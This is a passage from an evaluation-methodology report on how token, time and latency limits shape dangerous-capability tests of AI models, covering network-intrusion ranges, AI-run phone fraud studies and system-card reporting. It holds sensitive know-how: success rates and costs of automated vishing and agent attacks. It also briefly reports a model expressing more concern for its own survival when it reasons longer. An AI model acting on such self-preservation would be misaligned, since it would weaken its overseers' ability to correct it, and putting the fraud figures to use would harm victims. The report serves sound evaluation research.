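| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 s | 5.49–31.06 s | 13.52–86.08 s | 1.51 |

A model that usually responds quickly can sometimes take much longer. MiMo, a language model marketed for its speed, usually answered in under a second, but in Mario one response in twenty took more than 13 seconds. Evaluators should therefore report the slow responses as well as the median, since one long delay could end a phone call or a game.

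GPT-6.1-sol's median response in Snake took 14 seconds, so it would have to be about 21 times faster to respond within one move. If hardware ever made it that fast, its live score should approach its paused score, which is far above Jev's. A model that fails a live test only because it is slow may therefore pass later on faster servers, with no change to the model. Evaluators could detect this risk by also running the paused test.

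### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Even with a paused clock, more reasoning can make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers on tasks designed to produce this effect. In one task, a question says that someone has an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The model kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

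The effect of longer reasoning depended on the model and the task. When the distraction was computer code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

Some of the largest drops come from a comparison that is hard to interpret. Gema and colleagues let models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractions in the fruit question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest. But confusion may make a model write more, in which case stopping it earlier would not have helped. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

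*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures both by stopping a model at different points in its reasoning and sampling several answers at each point. For example, a model whose accuracy peaks at 80% after 4,000 tokens and ends at 72% after 10,000 would have used 60% of its tokens after the best stopping point and lost 8 percentage points of accuracy.

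An attacker could not count on recovering those 8 points, because finding the best stopping point requires knowing the right answers. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements also makes the peak look a little higher than it is.

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible mathematical explanation for why the problem may shrink as models improve. In the theory, a model learns an imperfect rule in training and applies it repeatedly as it reasons. If the rule is poor, each step eventually adds more error than it removes. Better training delays this point, so the model can reason for longer before extra steps stop helping. The theory describes a simplified system, but it fits AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets.

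Dangerous capability evaluations should test several reasoning settings instead of assuming that the highest is the most dangerous. Gema and colleagues recommend this for safety more generally, since Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned longer.

### How far games stand in for attacks

Games are good evidence that offline scores can fail to predict live ones, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Game designers choose how fast a game runs, and most games penalize waiting. Many attacks have no set pace and don't penalize waiting. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a private copy of a program loses nothing if the model spends an hour on each step.

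RealtimeBench is also easier than real life in some ways. Models receive a tidy description of the game, so they don't need time to interpret images, and they only have to pick from a list of legal moves. A model like Jev can do well in these conditions without being able to write a convincing sentence or a working exploit. An evaluation of live phone fraud would need to test speech. For an intrusion, the closest equivalent to a game that keeps moving is a network whose defenders respond.

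### Attacking a network that fights back

AISI's Zero Energy test had no such defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents defend simulated networks against Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders could change passwords, block connections and shut down suspicious programs.

On two simpler ranges with a one-hour limit, the attacker captured all 6 flags on one and 20 of 30 on the other when nobody defended them. When an agent on every machine, or one agent controlling all the machines, defended the network, the attacker captured no flags. The defenders secured the machines in 3 to 15 minutes, less time than the attacker took to capture its first flag in the undefended runs. A single agent guarding one machine was much less effective, because the attacker could usually go around it.

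Some of these defences would be unacceptable in a working company. On the larger of the two networks, the defenders blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, which would shut out customers and staff as well as attackers. A fairer test would require the defenders to keep the company's services running.

The researchers then used two ranges that were more realistic, and gave the defenders a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and the administrators' passwords. On the first range, a simulated technology company, the attacker needed 4 hours and 11 minutes to take over 11 machines when there was no defender. Against a defender using the same model, it needed more than 12 hours to take over 6 machines, but it still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defender had changed the staff's passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring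 system, where the attacker found a record of the new passwords.

On the second range, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48 minutes. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the defender's blocks and took over no machines. Without a defender, the attacker had eventually taken over 16 machines, but this took about 48 hours over five sessions, and in two of those sessions it controlled only 3. The defended run lasted less than seven hours, so the difference between 16 and zero probably overstates the defender's effect.

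Another reason for caution is that the attacker again took over nothing on the second range when a weaker model defended it, even though that defender had put its rules in the wrong places. Strong passwords and other existing protections were the main obstacles. Luck could also have made a large difference, because each combination of range and defender was run only once.

These experiments show that opposition can greatly reduce what a model achieves, but they don't isolate the effect of response time. To do that, an evaluator would have to keep the defenders the same and vary only the attacking model's response time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers a simpler kind of resistance, in which models must change their attack code to get past security software on each machine.

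### How quickly real intrusions unfold

Figures from security companies suggest roughly how fast a realistic test should run. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an attacker first accessing a network and moving to another system in it. For criminal groups in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began stealing data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

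Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports an even faster change in how criminals work together. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than 8 hours to hand its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the original break-in, so the 22 seconds doesn't include most of the preparation.

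Other intrusions are slow. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security investigations business, found that attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in the previous reporting period. It attributed the rise largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. All these companies sell security services and mainly see incidents their customers bring to them, so their figures may not represent intrusions in general.

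The 29-minute average breakout time is also a poor time limit for evaluations. It measures how fast attackers move, but evaluators need to know how long attackers have before someone stops them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, about 32 times the average breakout time, but an attacker who stayed undetected for 14 days could complete more than 20 runs of that length in sequence.

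Whether a model would get those 14 days depends on how much attention it attracts. On the second of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' realistic ranges, the attacking model set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. An evaluator could therefore let the model work without a time limit until it triggers an alert that a security team would investigate, then allow a fixed delay before defenders begin to cut off its access. Repeating the test with delays of ten minutes, an hour and a day would show how much the model's success depends on slow defenders.

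## Live voice fraud as a test case

A fraudulent phone call is a good test of the four views on budgets because the listener notices an odd silence almost at once. Defenders of a network, by contrast, may take hours to notice an intruder.

Long silences can make the victim suspicious, so *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) counted voice-changing software as live only if it delayed speech by no more than one second. That limit is a definition, not a measurement of when people become suspicious. The victim can also interrupt, go quiet while looking for a bank card, or speak to someone else in the room, and each time the model has to decide whether to talk. It cannot take back an unconvincing reply.

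The victim is also under time pressure. Someone who gets a strange email can leave it until the evening and ask a friend about it, but a caller can demand an answer before the victim has checked the story. A written test removes the time pressure on both the caller and the victim.

### Cloning, converting and conversing

AI phone fraud can involve three separate tasks, only one of which requires a model to hold a conversation. In a 2025 case described in SmarterArticles' *The Three-Second Theft* (2026), a retired woman in Florida heard what sounded like her daughter, crying and saying she had caused a car accident. A man then took over the call, said he was the daughter's lawyer, and asked for $15,000 in cash for bail, which the woman handed over within the hour.

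The cloned voice only had to deliver a short speech, which the fraudsters could have prepared beforehand and redone until it sounded right. If the man was a real person, no model had to respond to anything the woman said.

| Task | Who chooses the words | Time limit on the software | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice | The fraudster, before the call | None | Play recordings to listeners |
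| Converting speech live | The fraudster, during the call | About a second | Live calls with a human speaker |
| Conducting the conversation | The model | About a second, including any reasoning | Live calls with the model |

Criminals already sell software for the third task. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a voice phishing ("vishing") kit, studied by the security company Group-IB, in which a language model conducts the whole call in the voice of an invented bank employee. The kit's existence suggests that its makers expect buyers, but it doesn't show how often the calls succeed.

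### Voice agents on customer-service calls

Customer service is a useful stand-in for the conversational part of a fraud because both involve collecting details by phone and acting on them. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. Each agent spoke with a simulated customer, had one attempt at each task, and succeeded only if the company's records ended up correct.

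In the clean condition, the customer had an American accent and called from somewhere quiet. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, lost audio and interruptions. Ray and colleagues compared the results with those of two text models, one of which could reason before replying.

| | All tasks | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with reasoning (GPT-5) | 85% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
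| Text without reasoning (GPT-4.1) | 54% | 76% | 53% | 34% |
| xAI voice, clean | 51% | 48% | 46% | 58% |
| xAI voice, realistic | 38% | 39% | 36% | 40% |
| OpenAI voice, clean | 49% | 71% | 48% | 28% |
| OpenAI voice, realistic | 35% | 45% | 40% | 21% |
| Google voice, clean | 31% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| Google voice, realistic | 26% | 30% | 30% | 18% |

The best voice agent, xAI's, scored 47 points lower in realistic conditions than GPT-5 did in text. GPT-4.1 scored 31 points lower than GPT-5 in text, xAI's agent scored 3 points lower than GPT-4.1 in clean audio, and realistic conditions lowered the agent's score by another 13. Having no time to reason could therefore explain up to about two-thirds of the gap, and noise, accents and interruptions a little over a quarter. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because GPT-5 is also newer and generally stronger than GPT-4.1.

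The split is very different in retail, where agents spend much of the call collecting names, email addresses and order numbers. GPT-4.1 scored only 5 points below GPT-5, and OpenAI's voice agent scored only 5 points below GPT-4.1 in clean audio. Realistic conditions then lowered the voice agent's score by another 26 points. Fraud that aims to get someone's password is probably closer to these tasks than to telecom troubleshooting, so mishearing may limit it more than lack of reasoning time does.

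Ray and colleagues also added the complications one at a time in the retail tasks. On average, accents lowered success by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied a lot between agents. For example, accents lowered success by 18 points for xAI's agent but only 1 for Google's. The accents came from synthetic voices and may not represent real callers well.

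None of the agents handled conversational turn-taking well. Their average reaction times were between 0.90 and 1.15 seconds, close to the limit a phone call allows. OpenAI's was the fastest, but it also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark meant for someone else. xAI's interrupted the customer in 84% of turns. A fraud victim has more reason to hang up over these faults than a bank's customer, who may put up with them.

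### Newer voice models and the price of thinking

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026), published in August, is a broader test covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics, and guiding a pedestrian through a city. Of the five commercial agents tested, those that were best at conversation were not the best at completing tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest success rate on first attempts, at 49%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at 40%.

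OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-Realtime-2, in May, and described it in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) as its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". Users can choose how much it reasons. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, it takes 1.12 seconds to start speaking at the minimal setting and 2.33 seconds at the high one. Its score on a set of spoken reasoning questions rises from 71.8% to 96.6%. Reasoning for an extra 1.2 seconds therefore removes most of its errors on these questions, but live conversation works best with delays below half a second.

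Extra reasoning can also help with customer-service tasks. BestHub's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 37.7% at its high reasoning setting in Artificial Analysis' own run of τ-Voice. Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, lists a score of 26.2% at the minimal setting. Because this comparison uses a single model, it is better evidence of what reasoning adds than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

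Neither benchmark fully penalizes a model for thinking longer. Ray and colleagues' simulated customers are more patient than real ones, and in Bhosale and colleagues' simulation, a model's computing delay doesn't change the timing of events. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks agents by preference, Gemini's minimal setting ranks slightly above its high one, although the difference could be chance. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 ranked well below Gemini's minimal setting, even though it completed 94.7% of its tasks there and Gemini completed 74.6%. A test that counts only completed tasks may therefore identify one setting as the most dangerous when victims would find another more natural.

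Published scores for the same voice model can also differ widely. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 52.1% on τ-Voice in Artificial Analysis' run, but Claw Times gives 67.3% for the model at launch. This 15-point gap is larger than the effect of realistic audio on any agent in the original study, so evaluators need to publish their audio and reasoning settings with the score.

### The first automated fraud calls

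Two experiments from 2024 tested fraud directly. The models they used are now several generations old, so the results matter mostly as history.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Each played a secretary at an invented company and answered three automated calls, one of which tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number. All the information was fictitious, and the researchers did not tell participants in advance that the callers were AI.

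Overall, 52% of participants gave the caller the sensitive information. The share was 77% among those told only to act professionally and 33% among those who got the strongest warning, which mentioned earlier phone attacks on the company. The average fraudulent call cost about $0.39. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning the participants had received.

The automated callers were slow by the one-second standard. In a quarter of the calls, the average delay before a reply was more than 2.1 seconds, and about three-quarters of participants noticed delays. Some said the pauses revealed that the caller was an AI. Many participants still gave up the information, so a delay above one second doesn't by itself make a fraud fail. However, participants were paid to stay on the line and may have been more patient than a real secretary.

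Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to have disclosed something, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Participants also gave these ratings after learning that the callers were AI, so someone who had been fooled might have rated the voice more highly to explain the mistake. The result doesn't establish how much a better voice would have increased disclosure.

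Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an agent could carry out the rest of a scam once the victim believed it. A researcher played a credulous victim while the agent talked and operated real websites. The agent succeeded in 36% of 25 attempts, and its success rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the scam. One successful bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes.

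Fang and colleagues report an average cost of less than $0.75 per successful scam, which excludes failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success, as AISI and Irregular define it, is about $1.80 overall and $12.55 for the bank transfer. These figures are very rough because they rest on only five attempts at each scam, but a bank transfer could bring in far more than it costs.

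Voice agents had trouble taking down exact details in both experiments and in τ-Voice. Many of the failures in Fang and colleagues' experiment came from misheard usernames and passwords. Figueiredo and colleagues' system often interrupted people who were spelling something out, and Ray and colleagues found that agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them letter by letter. Better speech recognition might therefore make this kind of fraud more effective even if the model's reasoning and persuasion didn't improve, and an evaluator who tests only the text model would miss that change.

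### A larger study of recorded calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI voice systems with 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might. The share was 36% for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress.

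These percentages include people who were unsure, and saying yes in a survey is easier than sending money. Participants also couldn't question the caller or hang up. The results are therefore better for comparing scams than for predicting how many real calls would succeed. The odds that someone would comply were more than five times as high for the sister in distress as for a caller asking about a bank card.

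Heiding and colleagues estimate that paying someone US wages to make such calls would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. At those rates, recovering an estimated $16,000 in development costs would take more than seven months of continuous calling. A small fall in price or rise in success would considerably widen this thin margin. They conclude that the main risk for now is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion.

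### Whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested listeners with clones of 220 people's voices. When listeners heard a real voice followed by its clone, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group judged single clips and recognised the clones as AI about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

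The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and longer ones were easier to judge. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. A mother might notice that a cloned voice uses expressions her daughter wouldn't, but she might also be too frightened to think about it. An ethical experiment can't easily reproduce that fear.

Scam scripts seem to make detection harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners classified only 37.5% of scam-call clips correctly, worse than guessing. The study used 22 participants and four voices, two human and two synthetic, so the result may depend heavily on which voices the researchers chose.

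Heiding and colleagues' participants recognised AI voices more often, 70% of the time, but they recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, which suggests they suspected most callers of being AI. If half the calls were human, their overall accuracy would have been between 47% and 58%, close to guessing.

Recognising a voice as synthetic may not protect the listener. In Heiding and colleagues' study, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was AI. Many legitimate companies now use automated callers, so a synthetic voice is no longer proof of fraud.

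Automatic detectors also have to work quickly, because a correct verdict is little use after the money has gone. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to judge a call within its first few seconds. It was about 95% accurate on phone-quality audio, but it had trained on examples from every voice generator in the test. If one call in 1,000 were synthetic, then in every 100,000 calls a detector with that error rate would catch about 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine ones.

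### What a written test leaves out

Having experts grade a fraudulent script is a cheap way to test whether a model can invent a plausible story. But a script has no familiar voice, doesn't pressure its reader to act, and can't adapt to the victim.

Adapting to the victim may matter a lot. AI seems to be about as good as a skilled person when each sends a single message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), 54% of recipients clicked a link in AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. In *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, Gaetano (2026) reported on a romance-scam experiment, apparently by text chat, in which bots persuaded 46% of people to install an app, while human scammers persuaded 18%.

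The contrast suggests that AI gains an advantage when it can respond to what people say, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the human emails came from experts, and clicking a link is a smaller step than installing an app. A fairer comparison would use the same story and request in a fixed message, a live text chat and a phone call. Comparing the chat with the call would show whether a model keeps its advantage when it has only a second to reply.

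Developers have occasionally tested live persuasion. In the system card for GPT-4o, the safety report for that 2024 voice model, OpenAI compared the model's audio clips and spoken conversations with those of people and found the model no more persuasive. The test measured changes in political opinion, which is weak evidence of whether someone would give a caller their password. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, so none of the framework's capability thresholds depends on a test like this. The GPT-4o result is also of little use for judging GPT-Realtime-2, which can reason before it speaks.

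### What the fraud figures can and cannot show

In its report on 2025, the FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion in online crime losses reported to the FBI that year (SecureWorld, *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, 2026).

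Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. All other kinds of AI-related fraud accounted for $261 million. The AI total covers fake profiles, documents and videos as well as cloned voices, so we can't tell from it how much people lost to AI phone calls, let alone to calls that a model conducted by itself.

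The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) also recorded losses of $2.1 billion to fake technical support and $798 million to people posing as government officials. Fraudsters often commit both crimes by phone, but the totals don't separate phone calls from other methods or AI callers from human ones, so they don't measure losses to live AI voice fraud either.

The AI count also depends on whether victims mention AI in their complaints. Someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was synthetic, which would lower the count. The FBI warns that the count could be too low. Some victims may also wrongly report AI, since people in the listening studies often mistook human callers for AI.

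The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so it probably scaled up every category by the same factor to account for unreported crime. If so, its estimate adds no new evidence about AI's share of online crime.

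### Setting the limits for a phone fraud test

A shared token budget would barely constrain a test of phone fraud. The fraudulent calls in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment used fewer than 2,000 text tokens each on average, so AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens would cover about 1,300 of them. A reasoning model would use more, but the victim would lose patience long before the model used up the budget. Two evaluators could therefore use the same token budget and get very different results because one let the model pause for longer.

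Testing at the highest budget an attacker could afford has a similar problem if the evaluator spends the money on longer reasoning. An attacker could pay for more calls instead. $10,000 would pay for about 25,600 calls at $0.39 each. If only one in 1,000 succeeded, the attacker would have about 26 victims, at around $390 each. A high budget is therefore useful for estimating the scale of a fraud campaign.

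Matching the test to the threat works best here, provided the evaluator tests the whole system by voice, with people who can interrupt. But the evidence doesn't support a strict one-second cut-off, since people in the 2024 experiment often tolerated longer delays. A curve with delay instead of tokens on the horizontal axis would be better. An evaluator could run the same fraud with delays of half a second, one second, two seconds and four seconds, letting the model use the extra time to reason. The results would show when longer pauses start to lose more victims than better replies gain.

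Each delay would need its own group of participants. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 people per group, so testing four delays would take about 800. Recruiting them would cost about $4,000 at the rate Figueiredo and colleagues paid.

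## What evaluation reports say about budgets, and what they should say

A published capability score is hard to apply to a real attacker unless the reader knows the limits under which the model was tested. Developers usually publish these scores in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system card for a leading model in September 2026, and both companies gave the limits for some tests but not for others.

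### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The table lists the limits that the two companies give in their descriptions of six tests.

| Test | Attempts | Tokens or turns | Time |
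|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 5 in each of two conditions | 300 turns | Not stated |
| ExploitGym (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | 2 hours and 6 hours |
| RNA design (Anthropic) | 8 | 1 million tokens | 2 hours of tool calls |
| Virus shell prediction (Anthropic) | 8 in each of five conditions | 2 million tokens | 24 hours of tool calls |
| Long virology tasks (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
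| Virology troubleshooting (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In ExploitBench, a model has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It earns up to 16 "flags" per flaw as it progresses from causing a crash to running its own code. The model averaged 11.80 flags when Anthropic let it stop at any point, and 12.61 when the scaffold prompted it to continue if it stopped early without a full exploit. This suggests that the model sometimes stopped when it could have gone further.

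Anthropic also discloses that it turned the safeguards off and used the benchmark's scaffold. But a turn can be a one-line command or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so readers can't work out how much compute 300 turns allowed. Anthropic reports 222 full exploits in 410 runs for both conditions combined, so readers also can't tell how many exploits depended on the reminders.

ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, has a time limit. Results at both two and six hours are more useful than one score, because how models compare can change with the limit. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, reports that Opus 5 did well against Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours.

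A time limit also gives faster models more compute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the November models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors, and that an optional fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times normal speed for double the price. In two hours of continuous writing, fast mode could produce as much text as normal mode would in five. If an evaluator doesn't report the speed, readers may credit a higher score to better hacking skills when it came from faster service.

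Anthropic describes budgets most completely for two biology tests. In one, the model has two hours and 1 million tokens to study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. The time limit roughly matches the two to three hours allowed to the 57 people who took the same test, so readers can compare the results. But Anthropic doesn't explain which tokens count towards the token limit. With 2,000 new tokens per turn, the model would get about 31 turns if the limit includes the history it rereads each turn, or 500 if it covers only new text.

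On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of these tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had used pass@5, the best of five attempts, for its long virology tasks. A score of 0.81 would be less impressive as a pass@5 result than as an average, and readers of the new card can't tell which it is.

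Small changes to the testing software can also affect scores. After Anthropic updated a virology quiz to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and they don't affect its conclusions, but a reader comparing cards could easily mistake them for a change in the models.

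OpenAI acknowledges that "longer rollouts" (longer runs) might produce higher scores. For the four biology tests linked to its High threshold, it describes the questions and the experts' scores but gives no number of attempts, token cap or time limit. The omission hardly matters for the virology troubleshooting test, where GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% against a threshold of 31%. It matters more for ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory procedures, where the model scored 41.4% against a threshold of 54%. Counting refusals as correct answers raises the score only to 45.4%, and readers can't tell whether more attempts or longer reasoning would bring it up to the threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

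OpenAI gives more detail elsewhere in the card. It reports three attempts at each question in its tests of deliberate underperformance, and it shows how well the model resists misuse as an attacker makes more attempts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of OpenAI's results, reports that in one cyber test the model solved 88.0% of reverse-engineering tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Publishing both figures shows how much success depends on retrying.

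Two tests with the same name can also have very different conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with Dyno Therapeutics to test whether a model can predict which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and web search. Anthropic gave its model a powerful graphics processor, but no internet access and no labelled examples of the kind in the test. The companies also scored the predictions differently, so the results don't show which model is better.

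Tests with human teams also have time limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card on an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to complete a scientific plan with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. These figures show how much time the model might save, but not what a team could do with the model in six months.

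### Google, Meta and the 2025 comparison

In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded pass@30 for Anthropic and pass@12 for OpenAI on similar cyber tasks. It found that Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention using tools or parallel attempts, and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no dangerous capability tests.

In the same month, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) criticised Meta for offering only a vague statement about its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Without knowing the number of attempts, time limits or tools, readers can't judge how thoroughly Meta looked for uplift.

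In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz later complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving many of the results. He made the same complaint about parts of Anthropic's much longer card.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting results from five trials per flaw on ExploitBench, while OpenAI was reporting first-attempt and four-attempt scores on a different test. Both kinds of results are easier to interpret than pass@30 alone, but the two companies still have no common rule for the number of attempts.

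### What government and independent evaluators report

AISI usually states its token limit and number of attempts next to the result. For example, it reports that in a comparison of open-weight and closed models on 70 cyber tasks, each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These figures are enough for readers to see that the test might miss successes that take longer.

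For The Last Ones, AISI plots completed steps against token use and shades the range between the best and worst runs. A dashed line at 10 million tokens marks where the sample sizes shrink. Without it, readers might give the right-hand side of the chart as much weight as the left.

Reports should also state the exact version of the model. AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. If a report gives only the name "Mythos Preview", readers can't tell which version produced the score.

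Government evaluators sometimes leave out limits too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was about to be released as open weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts within a "standard 100M token limit", and reached step 17 of 32 on average. The institutes also disclose that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

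For ExploitBench, the same report gives no token, turn or time limit. Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models wrote 20 on average. If all the models had the same budget, such a large gap probably reflects a real difference between them. But the zero is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do after downloading the weights, because the attacker could run the model for as long as they liked.

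METR (2026) discloses a different kind of limit, on the evaluator's access. Under an unpaid agreement, METR used API access and some information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The conclusions date from September 23, almost seven weeks before publication. Readers need these details because an evaluator with restricted access may be unable to draw out a model's full ability, however large the token budget.

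### The minimum informative budget

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" so that it can tell an incapable model from one that ran out of budget. It is doing this by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing with more compute.

Suppose a model can solve 12 tasks with 10 million tokens, 15 with 25 million, and the same 15 with 50 million or 100 million. The minimum informative budget for this model and set of tasks would be about 25 million tokens. A failure below that budget might only mean that the run was too short, so a failure above it is better evidence that the model can't do the task with that scaffold.

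The evaluator has to go well beyond the minimum budget at least once to find it, so the first test doesn't save compute. The minimum may also be wrong for the next model, since newer models have tended to keep improving at larger budgets. As a rough starting point, in AISI's data an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on a week-long task. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore probably too low for evaluators to interpret a failure on a 20-hour attack.

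### How a timeout can look like inability

Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, shows how these limits work in practice. An evaluator can set several for each attempt at a task:

- A token limit ends the attempt when the model has used a certain total.
- A message limit counts the messages in the conversation.
- A time limit counts all the time that passes, including delays.
- A working-time limit leaves out time spent waiting to retry a request or to use shared resources.

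When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the model has produced. An unfinished attack has usually not captured the flag, so it counts as a failure. The log records which limit ended the attempt, but readers can't see this if the evaluator publishes only an average.

Suppose ten runs share a connection that allows a million tokens a minute, and the evaluator limits each run to 50 million tokens and two hours. Each run gets 100,000 tokens a minute, so it can use at most 12 million before time runs out. A report that gives only the token cap would overstate the budget at least fourfold, and the resulting failures would look like limits of the model's ability. A working-time limit, which doesn't count time spent waiting for the server, would avoid much of this problem.

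### Reporting standards and legal duties

STREAM, a standard published in August 2025, sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. Experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies contributed to it. The standard covers how developers elicited a model's capabilities and how many times they ran a test, and includes a three-page template. It wasn't written for evaluations of long cyberattacks, where token caps and timeouts matter more.

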